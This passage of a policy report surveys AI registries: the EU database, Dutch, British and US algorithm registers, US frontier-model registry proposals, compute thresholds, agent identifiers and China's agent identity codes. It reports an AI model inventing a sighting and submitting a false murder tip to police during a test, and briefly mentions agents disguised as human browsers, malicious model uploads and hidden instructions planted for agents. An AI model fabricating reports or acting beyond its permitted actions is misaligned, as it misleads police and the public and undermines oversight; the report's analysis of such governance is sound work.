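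The two records are not linked. An investigator might find a hiring tool in the database and a model on the list without any sign that one runs on the other. The Commission's AI Office is in the best position to connect them because it supervises the models, and the Omnibus widened its authority over systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. When a small firm builds on someone else's model, a national regulator would usually have to ask the firm which model it uses.

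### How older public registers have fared

Several governments already publish registers of the algorithms their own agencies use. These registers rely on self-declaration, as the EU database will, and auditors have checked how complete they are.

The Netherlands opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority, partly using a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The register passed 1,000 entries in 2025. However, for *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they were using or testing. They reported 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

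That 5% makes rule-breaking look more common than it was, because many of the 433 systems were experiments or simple office tools, and Dutch law did not yet oblige agencies to register them. But it shows how incomplete a voluntary register can be. The organisations told an auditor about hundreds of systems that they had not disclosed to the public, so the main obstacle cannot have been that they did not know which systems they had.

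The British government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing such tools, in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. That November, *The Guardian* reported that the public register had nine entries, none of them from the Home Office or the welfare system, although procurement records showed dozens of contracts for AI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, admitted that the public sector had not taken transparency seriously enough. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the register had 33 entries in January 2025, which it still considered far too few.

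The British requirement was government policy, and there was no fine for ignoring it. Press attention seems to have achieved more in a month than the requirement had in the previous nine.

The United States has the largest of the three registers. An executive order of December 2020 told federal agencies to list their uses of AI each year, and Congress later made this a legal requirement. The 2024 inventory had more than 1,700 entries when first published that December. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish theirs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed an earlier round in its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of them had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data.

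American auditors and journalists have nevertheless found the inventory useful. The GAO later compared the 2023 and 2024 lists at 11 agencies and found that uses of generative AI had risen from 32 to 282. In January 2026 *WIRED* used the Department of Homeland Security's inventory to identify NEC as the company behind Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that immigration agents point at people in the street. The public had learned of the app seven months earlier, from leaked emails obtained by the news site 404 Media. Under the EU's rules, the entry for such an app would be in the closed section of the database.

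Court cases that depend on an entry in any of these registers are hard to find. In the best-known Dutch case, a court in The Hague ruled in 2020 to stop the government's SyRI system for detecting welfare fraud, almost three years before the national register opened. Campaigners had learned about SyRI from legislation and information requests.

### Whether a missing entry is easy to punish

This record supports the common objection that self-declared registers mostly list organisations that were already careful. A company that intends to break the rules on hiring software has no reason to list that software in a public database. People may then mistake a long list of respectable products for the whole market.

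Supporters of compulsory registers reply that a missing entry is itself an offence that is easy to prove. Showing that a hiring tool discriminates can take months of testing and expert argument, while checking whether it is in a database takes a minute. The regulator can then use the missing entry as a reason to look more closely at the tool.

The reply works only if the regulator can also show that the system exists and that the duty applied to it. The second can be hard to show, as it is for hiring software in New York City. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered.

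The EU came close to repeating this mistake. Under the Commission's proposal, a provider with no entry could have answered that it had judged its system not to be high-risk, and the regulator would have had to dispute that judgement before it could prove anything. The final law requires an entry for self-exempted systems too, so a provider without one can only claim that its product has no use listed in Annex III. That is much harder to claim about software sold for ranking job applicants. Keeping the duty therefore mattered far more for enforcement than for the few lines of information in each entry.

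A provider that fails to register a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with about $14,000 under China's 2022 rules. The Act sets no such figure for failing to register a self-exempted system and leaves the penalty mostly to national law. The AI Office can fine companies for any breach, but only for the systems it supervises. A provider that deliberately misclassifies a system to avoid the rules also faces fines, and Article 80 explicitly allows regulators to use the database to look for such cases. For instance, they could examine every recruitment product whose maker calls it preparatory.

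Finding systems that have no entry at all is harder. An auditor's survey exposed the omissions in the Netherlands, procurement records exposed them in Britain, and a leak did so in the American case. European regulators will need similar outside sources, such as complaints from competitors, job applicants and trade unions. Public buyers should help, because Article 26 forbids public authorities to use a high-risk system that they find is not registered. A supplier that wants government contracts has a commercial reason to register, much as Chinese companies file to get into app stores. Private employers and banks face no such ban, and their own use of these systems will stay off the register.

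## Registering frontier models in the United States

The United States has no national registry of AI models. The nearest thing to one will open in New York on 1 January 2027, when the largest developers of frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose models) must start filing statements with the state's financial regulator. New York will list the companies but not their models.

### The case for a national registry

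In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. They proposed that developers register any large model with capabilities near or slightly above GPT-4's. Each developer would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities in confidence, but would not hand over the model or the data. In the United States, an office in the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security department could hold the records.

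They also wanted to make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or to use its services. A bank buying an AI service would therefore ask its supplier for proof of registration. A developer that filed deceptive information could lose its registration, and then no one could legally use its model.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out a fuller design, which Hadfield helped to write. A company would register a model before releasing it to the public and check the entry twice a year. It would report its legal name and contacts, the model's size and general architecture, the computing power and data used in training, and the security protecting the model. It would also share the results of its own safety tests, but the registry would not require any particular test.

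Most of this would stay confidential. The public would get a searchable list of registered models, each with a unique identifier, so business customers could check what they were buying. Developers that failed to file and businesses that used unregistered models would face fines. The government would run the registry itself, with little outsourcing.

A model would have to be registered if it met any one of these conditions:

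- Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- Its training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- It uses at least 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to process each token.
- Its training took at least 10²³ operations and it specialises in a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has shown that it makes work in one easier.

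McKernon and colleagues chose numbers just above the models of early 2024, so that developers would not have to file for old products.

### The federal reports that ended in 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used the 10²⁶ threshold, with a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers of models above these thresholds had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, who owned the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected the weights, and how the model had performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the following six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

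Under the order, officials would have learned about a model while its developer was still training it. McKernon and colleagues propose registering models only at public release, which would miss any model that a company uses only in-house. They accept this gap so that developers don't have to register experiments, but acknowledge that a model can cause harm before release, for example if someone steals it.

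### What New York and California require

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large developer is one whose corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, overlaps heavily with the RAISE Act but does not require a disclosure statement.

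| What the developer provides | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of its identity, owners and contacts | Filed with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Not required |
| Plan for managing catastrophic risks | Published on its website | Published on its website |
| Report on each new frontier model | Published on its website | Published on its website |
| Summary of risks from using its models in-house | Sent to the same office, normally every three months | Sent to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |

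Incident reports go to the same two offices, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explain.

Developers must renew the New York statement every two years, or sooner if the details change. A privately held developer names everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a listed company names only owners of 50% or more, and will often have none. The office publishes the list of filers without their contact details. Developers must each pay a share of the office's costs, so they cannot weaken it by withholding money.

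The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The state's attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document and up to $3 million for each later one. Customers are not required to check the list.

The reports on individual models contain much of what a basic registry would need, including the release date, intended uses and restrictions. But each company publishes them on its own website, and the Act does not require the office to collect them or give the models identifiers. The office could change this without a new law, because it decides what the disclosure statement must contain and can write rules requiring further reports or publication. Requiring each filer to list its current and past models would be a modest addition.

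*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This makes sense for safety rules, because a company's security and management affect everything it builds. It is less helpful for tracing harm, because an investigator needs to know which model was running.

### Proposals in Congress

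In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a federal version of New York's list. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and defined a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, these developers would have had to register. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have received the registrations (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

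By December Congress had three main proposals before it: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and mentions no public registry in any of the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so the regulator would build up a record of approved models, whether or not it published one. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would give officials far more information than a filing could.

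The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. It has led to a 31 December deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, but its announced commitments do not include a registry.

Two other bills come closer to recording individual models. The CLEAR Act, which the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) announced in February, would require a notice to the Register of Copyrights summarizing the copyrighted works used to build a new generative model before it is released to the public. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If Congress passed several of these bills, a developer might describe the same model to three federal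 offices, each with its own records.

### Working out whether a model crosses the threshold

Outsiders can estimate the computing power used to train a model with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and McKernon and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 trillion training tokens. On that estimate, training took 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10¹³), or about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 39% of the American threshold but almost four times the EU's. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and would count as a frontier model in New York.

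An estimate of training compute has to count only the parameters the model uses for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the threshold, though it was among the strongest downloadable models when it came out.

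The formula also leaves out much of what makes current models capable.

After a model has learned from its main body of text, developers often have it attempt many tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Suppose the first stage takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the second takes 3 × 10²⁵. New York's law counts both stages, which puts the model over the threshold. An outsider who knows only the size of the model and the size of its training text would miss the second stage and conclude that the model falls below the threshold.

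**Fine-tuned copies.** Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small amount of new data. New York counts the computing power used for both the original training and the fine-tuning, so a lightly altered copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model. But the Act defines a developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the amount of computing power that makes a model a frontier model. A start-up that adds a little training to another company's model therefore probably has nothing to file, and its low revenue would usually exempt it from the disclosure statement anyway.

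Programmers can combine two related models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computing power. The law does not specify how to count the computing power used to train the merged model. Adding the two models' totals would count the original training twice if both descend from the same model.

The threshold does not count computing power used at run time. A model that produces 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about 100 times as much as one that stops after 500, and it can often solve harder problems.

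The threshold is still useful for finding companies that can afford enormous training runs. It is a much weaker measure of danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to train better models with fewer operations. McKernon and colleagues regard it as a stopgap until tests of capability improve. The July FRONTIER Act would have let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, which is an odd choice when more efficient training lets smaller runs produce dangerous models.

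### Modified models and Hugging Face

Even a developer that keeps its model on its own servers may have many versions to register. OpenAI's GPT-3 included eight models at its release, and by 2024 the name covered at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues suggest one entry per family, much as American regulators let a drug company register several doses of one medicine together. The developer would give full details for the most capable version and only the names of the less capable ones. A version that exceeded the previous maximum in size, training data or computing power by 20% would need its own full filing. All models in a family would have to meet the same security requirements, which would discourage companies from grouping unrelated models.

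This works because one company controls every version. Once people can download the weights, anyone can make a new version without telling the developer. A registry could store a digital fingerprint of the original file, a short number calculated from its contents. The fingerprint would identify exact copies, but it changes completely if someone alters a single parameter. For example, rounding the parameters to shrink the file produces a new fingerprint, even though the model behaves almost identically.

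In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. The two models have the same architecture and size but differ in the behaviour that Chinese officials test before accepting a filing. A useful registry would treat R1 1776 as a separate model and record that it came from R1.

Hugging Face, a private company, keeps the fullest public record of such relationships. It hosts more than two million models, each at an address made up of an account name and a model name, and keeps a history of changes to the files. Uploaders can state which model theirs came from and whether they fine-tuned it, merged it with another or compressed it, and the site uses their answers to draw a family tree. No government registry described so far records descent in this way.

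Hugging Face, however, catalogues files and makes few of the checks that a registry of responsible parties would need. Uploaders describe their own models, can leave out the parent model and can use a pseudonym. The site generally lacks models that companies offer only through their own services, including most of the leading American ones. In 2025 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that an attacker could register the name of a deleted account and upload a malicious model at an old model's address. Software that fetched the old model by name would then download the attacker's version. A registry can prevent this by never reusing a name.

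Hugging Face also decides what stays on its site. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that its creator had fine-tuned on posts from an extremist-filled internet forum, but people who already had the model kept their copies. Google, Amazon and Nvidia, which all release models, invested in Hugging Face in 2023. A state that relied on this catalogue would therefore depend on a business with ties to some of the companies listed, although the investments don't show that those companies influence its decisions.

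A ban on unregistered models would be enforced differently for closed and open models. If a developer runs a model only on its own servers, officials can order the developer to cut off access. For an open model, they would need Hugging Face to remove it and cloud companies to refuse to run it. Few people can run a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B at home, so officials could enforce the ban effectively through the cloud companies. The ban would be harder to enforce on smaller models, which can run on private computers, and foreign sites could still host models of any size.

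This limits how useful the American plans are for tracing harm. Investigators already know who makes the leading closed models. They have much more trouble tracing a modified open model from an anonymous uploader, and the thresholds exclude most of those. If the agent that made the false bookings in Lisbon ran on such a model, New York's list might at best lead them to the company that trained the original.

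### Licensing, secrecy and state laws

Opponents of a national registry fear that it would become a licensing system. McKernon and colleagues reply that their proposed registry would not require models to meet safety standards and is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But they also write that it could later support licences, limits on access and compulsory off switches. A registry already has the main power of a licensing authority if customers may use only registered models and officials can remove entries. China's registry developed in much this way within two years. The fear is therefore reasonable, and a law could address it by limiting the grounds for removal and letting developers appeal to a court.

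Even without a registry, the government has stopped a model. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control order that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, officials acted because another company told them of a way around Fable's safeguards, not because systematic testing had shown it to be riskier than other models. A registry would not have prevented this, but the case shows that informal power can be at least as arbitrary as a formal system, and harder for a developer to challenge.

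Secrecy is a more practical problem. A single database describing how every leading model works and how its developer guards the weights would be a valuable target for spies and thieves. Both registry proposals leave the weights and training data with the developer and call for strong security, but collecting less would be safer still. Tracing a model requires only its name, version, parent model, developer and a contact, most of which could be public. Officials could ask the company for technical details only when they had a reason to.

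Companies also complain about conflicting state laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois. In the Office of Congressman Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, supporters of the July bill promised uniform rules in place of a "fifty-state" patchwork. That bill would have overridden some state laws, but none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

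So far the burden on developers looks small. Morrison Foerster finds that New York and California require identical risk plans and model reports, so a developer can write each document once. New York's extra statement is a short form that a company with $500 million in revenue can easily complete. The burden would grow if states numbered models separately or disagreed about when a modified model needs a new entry. States could avoid this by accepting each other's registrations, as McKernon and colleagues suggest for national registries, and by agreeing on a common identifier before any of them issues its own.

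## Identifiers for individual AI agents

Investigators could use a registry of models to learn who trained the model behind the false bookings in Lisbon, but not how many running copies of it made the bookings or which company could stop those copies. Researchers have proposed identifiers for individual agents to provide this information, and Chan and colleagues described the basic design in 2024.

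### What an identifier would carry

In this design, the identifier has two parts. One names the system, such as a travel company's booking agent, and stays the same for every copy. The other belongs to a single instance. The deployer then attaches information about the agent or links to it. For an agent that books hotels, the full record might look like this:

| Information | Example | Who could vouch for it |
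|---|---|---|
| Instance | The copy that one user started on Friday evening | The deployer |
| Deployer | The travel company, with a contact for complaints | A registry of companies |
| Model and system | Test results and known weaknesses | The developer |
| Permissions | One room in Lisbon, up to €200 a night, until Sunday | The user |
| Incident history | Earlier complaints about the same system | Whoever keeps the incident database |
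| Related agents | The agent that created this one | The deployers of both agents |

No single organisation knows all of this first-hand, so a central registry would have to take much of it on trust or link to records that others keep. Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers start with just three items: a description of the system and its risks, a database of incidents involving that system, and the identifiers of related agents.

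Deployers would also need rules for when an agent counts as new. If a user reopens a saved conversation, Chan and colleagues would keep the old identifier, because earlier incidents may still help explain the agent's behaviour. If the user asks for a second version of an answer and continues with both, each branch would get its own identifier, linked to the original. A user could get around these rules by copying an old conversation into a new one.

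The deployer's software would send the identifier with every request to a website and every message to another agent. To stop an attacker from copying a valid identifier onto other requests, the deployer would have to sign the identifier together with the content of the message. The website would keep both in its log.

Websites can already block a misbehaving agent by cancelling its access key or refusing its network address. But cancelling a key stops the agent on only one service, and refusing an address may also block other people who share it. Chan and colleagues imagine a shopping assistant that malfunctions and floods forums and search engines with messages. Each site can block the assistant only from its own service. With a common identifier, the deployer would receive several complaints about the same instance and could shut it down everywhere. Stopping malfunctions is a more convincing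 use for identifiers than catching criminals, because neither the user nor the deployer has a reason to hide.

### A signed permission from the user

A website also needs to know what the user has allowed the agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes communicating these permissions with technology that already connects online services. When someone lets a calendar app read their travel plans from an airline, the two companies can use OAuth, a protocol that gives an app limited access to an account. An extension called OpenID Connect also handles logins by having one company, the OpenID provider, confirm the user's identity to other websites.

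For the hotel agent, the process would have four steps:

1. The user logs in with the OpenID provider.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider as their delegate. The company that supplies the agent could do this automatically in the background.
3. The user signs a "delegation token", a credential that states what the agent may do and when the permission ends. The token contains digital fingerprints of the user's and the agent's own credentials, so nobody can transfer the permission to another agent.
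4. The agent presents the token to the booking site, which checks it with the provider.

The token can also describe what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues give the example of an agent that helps a doctor with diagnoses but can only read text. A medical website could use this information to warn the doctor that the agent had skipped a specialist's video.

South and colleagues want ordinary software to enforce the permissions, because plain-language instructions are ambiguous and an attacker may trick an agent into ignoring them. A user could still write that an agent may open the folders for one project but not the financial ones. An AI system would turn this into an exact list of folders, and the user would approve the list. But people who receive too many requests for approval start to accept them without reading them.

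Permissions become harder to control when an agent runs as many copies. If ten copies each present the same token for a €500 purchase, they could spend €5,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving each purchase against a shared limit before the payment goes through. It would also check agents against the company record of what human employees may approve. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the paper describes, already ties the user's signed consent to the contents of a particular transaction.

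### Who would issue identifiers

Chan and colleagues expect deployers to issue most identifiers, because deployers can see when a user starts a new instance. People who run agents on their own computers have no deployer, so the 2024 paper suggests an automated service for them, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates to websites. Unless such a service also checked the applicant's identity, it could show that two requests came from the same agent but not who was running the agent.

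If deployers issue their own identifiers, nobody needs to keep a central list of agents. Someone still has to make sure that no two deployers use the same system name, and to publish each deployer's public key. A registry for this purpose would be far smaller and less sensitive than a list of agents, since it would list only deployers.

South and colleagues give the central role to OpenID providers. This would be quick to set up because websites already rely on these companies for logins. However, Google is one of them and also sells agents. Such a provider could learn which services its rivals' agents use, or make it hard for those agents to register. South and colleagues also discuss an alternative in which the user or agent holds signed credentials and shows them directly to a website, so they do not always depend on one provider. This alternative would need more work to match the existing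 system in areas such as revocation.

Other organisations could add certificates, for example to confirm that someone regularly reviews an agent's actions. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that certifiers can be careless or captured. They cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, probably because dubious sites had the most to gain from being certified. An agent registry that sold certificates without checking applicants could also attract dubious customers.

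The 2025 paper leaves open whether a registry of agent identifiers is necessary. None of these proposals names an overseer or explains who would pay, though deployers would bear much of the cost if they issued the identifiers themselves.

### Who could demand them

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but not which one. Governments could go further and require banks, for instance, to ask for an identifier before an agent makes a large payment. Even without a law, websites could limit how many requests an unidentified agent can make, large companies could refuse to deal with such agents, and people's own software could warn them about these agents.

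In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended limited trials of identifiers rather than a universal requirement. The trials would cover uses where agents can do the most damage, such as large financial transactions and phone calls or messages to people. Agents without identifiers would keep some access, partly because nobody yet knew how a wider system would affect society.

### How many agents identify themselves

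*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had published about 30 widely used agents by 31 December 2025. The researchers chose these from 95 candidates found with AI search tools. To qualify, an agent had to carry out a broad range of tasks with little supervision, be open to the public and work without programming skills. It also had to be popular, come from a developer worth at least $1 billion, or come from a developer that had joined one of several AI safety and transparency initiatives. The final list had 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 tools for automating business tasks.

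For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Suppliers of business tools generally leave disclosure to their customers.

Agents also identified themselves to websites inconsistently. Seven had a published, stable name and set of network addresses that a website could check. Six sent requests under a name like that of the Chrome browser, from home or local network addresses, so they looked like human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. A website can use that signature to confirm which product sent a request, but not which user's instance sent it.

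These figures come from public documents, not tests, so some of the 21 agents may disclose more in practice than their developers have written down. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four agents. Some companies have probably changed their practices in the past year.

The Index is a small registry of agents, run by academics with funding from MATS, a research training programme. It shows that outsiders can document the leading products without legal powers. But it covers products, not instances, and leaves out agents that companies use only in-house.

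Some developers have a commercial reason to hide their agents. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent when it visited Amazon's shop, and later sued. Perplexity argues that an assistant acting for a user should have the same access as a human assistant. Flanagan points out that an agent can compare prices and complete a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement. Shops that depend on advertising may therefore want to identify agents so they can block them.

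### Government and standards work in 2026

American officials have called for agent identities but have not proposed a public registry, while China is developing official identity codes. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, said the government had no common system for identifying AI agents across agencies. Cossa explained that traditional security gives each user and device as little access as possible, while agents receive everything they need to work independently. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compared the missing identity to a birth certificate. Cossa's office planned to begin testing identity tools in the autumn.

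Identifying agents is much easier within an intelligence agency than on the open web, because the agency controls its own networks and can refuse to run any agent it has not registered. A hotel website has no such control over its visitors.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government and industry, has begun to publish advice on agent identity. Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), a NIST post from August, presents identity as a foundation that agents need. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October, in a series on identifying agents and controlling what they may do. Blog posts are not binding, but companies often follow NIST's guidance voluntarily.

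Engineers are still working out what an agent's identifier should identify. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took up the question at its November meeting in San Francisco. According to Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, the group responsible for OAuth met with a group that works on identities for running software to discuss how OAuth's identifiers have blurred the difference between a program and one instance of it. The problem gets worse when an agent creates a second agent to do part of a task, because a website may need to know about either agent, or only that the request is authorised.

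Another session covered tracing actions back through a chain of agents. Flanagan expects that deciding when to use these tools and what information to send through them will be at least as hard as building them.

### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description.

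The email alerting the police to the tip went to spam, and nobody investigated the tip. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September and disclosed it publicly on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Nobody noticed the tip for 72 days. An identifier could have shortened this delay, but only if the police website had checked for one. Its software could then have rejected the tip within seconds, or labelled it as the work of an agent and sent Anthropic a complaint. An identifier that was only recorded in the website's log would have made no difference, because nobody was looking there. It also wouldn't have helped Anthropic find the tip sooner, because the company already had a record of what its model had done but took ten weeks to find the problem in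 it.

Another 11 days passed before Anthropic told the public, although it may have told the police earlier. An identifier would not have shortened this delay either, because Anthropic knew by then which model had sent the tip and which website had received it. A legal deadline for reporting such incidents would have been more useful.

Identifiers are best at reducing the delay in tracing a sender, but that delay never arose in this case. If an officer had spotted the false tip on 19 July, the police would have had to find out who sent it, perhaps by asking an internet provider to trace a network address. A signed identifier could have led them to Anthropic in minutes.

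Better limits on the agent could have prevented the incident. Anthropic had told the model not to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms. Software that let the model read pages but not submit forms would have stopped the tip regardless of the instructions. The case therefore supports South and colleagues' argument for enforceable permissions more strongly than it supports identifiers.

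### Privacy for the people behind agents

Police tip lines also show why some people would object to identifiers. A witness to a murder may have good reason to stay anonymous and might use an agent to fill in the tip form. If every agent carried an identifier that led to its user, fewer witnesses might come forward. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al.) raises similar concerns about whistleblowers and people whose safety depends on anonymity.

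Even an identifier without a name would let websites link their records about one person. Agents may also reveal more than browsing does, because their requests can include a person's goals and limits. In Flanagan's example, a single request for a flight reveals a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the user is hiding from their employer, although an airline needs only part of that information.

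The 2024 paper lists further risks. Companies could rank users by their agents' records and unfairly refuse to serve some, and a government could force deployers to reveal who was using a particular agent. The 2025 paper adds that attackers could use identifiers to pick out valuable targets and plant hidden instructions on websites those agents visit.

The usual reply is that an identifier can work like a licence plate, with a trusted intermediary holding the user's name and releasing it only when necessary, such as for a criminal investigation. People would then have to trust the intermediary and the officials who can demand its records. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be allowed to ask for a name and under what conditions, although these rules matter more for privacy than the identifier's format does.

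Privacy also conflicts with keeping an incident history. If an agent gets a new identifier for each task, websites cannot track it between tasks, but they also cannot see whether it has caused trouble before. The best compromise is probably to record incidents by system, as Chan and colleagues suggest for early trials. A hotel could then see that a travel company's agent had drawn a dozen complaints without learning anything about the guest's past bookings. A separate history for each agent would be more useful when agents work on their own for months, and Chan and colleagues think it may eventually be appropriate.

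### Agents that show no identifier

Fraudsters will not volunteer an identifier, but Chan and colleagues reply that websites can treat a missing one as a reason for caution, just as browsers warn people about sites without a valid security certificate. A fraudster would then have to either obtain an identifier, which might leave a trail, or accept slower service and closer checks.

The comparison with browsers has a flaw. A missing certificate stands out because every website is supposed to have one, but a missing agent identifier does not, because human visitors have none. An agent that imitates a person using Chrome would therefore go unnoticed unless the website could tell people and agents apart, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use for this, are unreliable. The website could instead ask all visitors to prove that they are human, but that would reduce everyone's privacy by imposing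 identity checks even on people who have never used an agent.

Rewards may work better than restrictions at getting honest developers to use identifiers. Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that websites offer agents a separate entrance with simpler pages and higher request limits, and ask for an identifier there. They warn that this offer will become less attractive as agents get better at using ordinary websites, so there may be little time to establish the habit of using identifiers.

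A strict requirement would also give criminals a reason to steal or borrow valid identifiers. An innocent user might struggle to prove that someone else had used their identifier to commit fraud. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

Identifiers work best where a service can turn away anyone it cannot identify, as a bank can. Other businesses can ask unidentified customers for another form of assurance. If the Lisbon booking site had required either a verified identifier or a deposit for each room, a fraudster without an identifier would have had to pay a thousand deposits, and the site would not have needed to work out which customers were human.

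## China's identity codes for AI agents

China issued its first official identity codes for AI agents, about 2,000 of them, in July 2026. The codes follow a national standard, GB/Z 185-2026, which the China Electronics Standardization Institute drafted with more than 70 companies. They are meant to identify the agents themselves, unlike China's algorithm and generative AI filings, which record products. At least two other Chinese state bodies have been building agent identity systems, and it is unclear whether any of the systems will accept another's entries.

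### An agent's path through the standard

PlusStd's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a listing by a seller of standards, dates the part of the standard on identity codes to 22 May 2026. China's market regulator announced all seven parts on 26 June. They cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, discovery, interaction and the use of outside tools. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the regulator wants a single identity framework for all agents.

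Much of the purpose is commercial. Agents from different suppliers often cannot work together. Lu (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, reports that shared components should cut development work and bring products to market sooner. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) says that foreign protocols such as MCP, which connects AI systems to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, do not fully meet the industry's needs.

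Suppose a travel company in Hangzhou wants its booking agent to deal with hotels' agents. Under the standard, as the ministry explains it, the agent would go through five steps:

1. The company applies to an "identity registration service provider", which acts as a registrar and verifies the agent.
2. The provider opens an account for the agent, allocates a unique code and issues a credential.
3. The company registers a description of the agent's abilities, so that other agents can find it.
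4. When the agent contacts a hotel's agent, each authenticates the other before they do any business. The hotel's system then decides what the booking agent may do.
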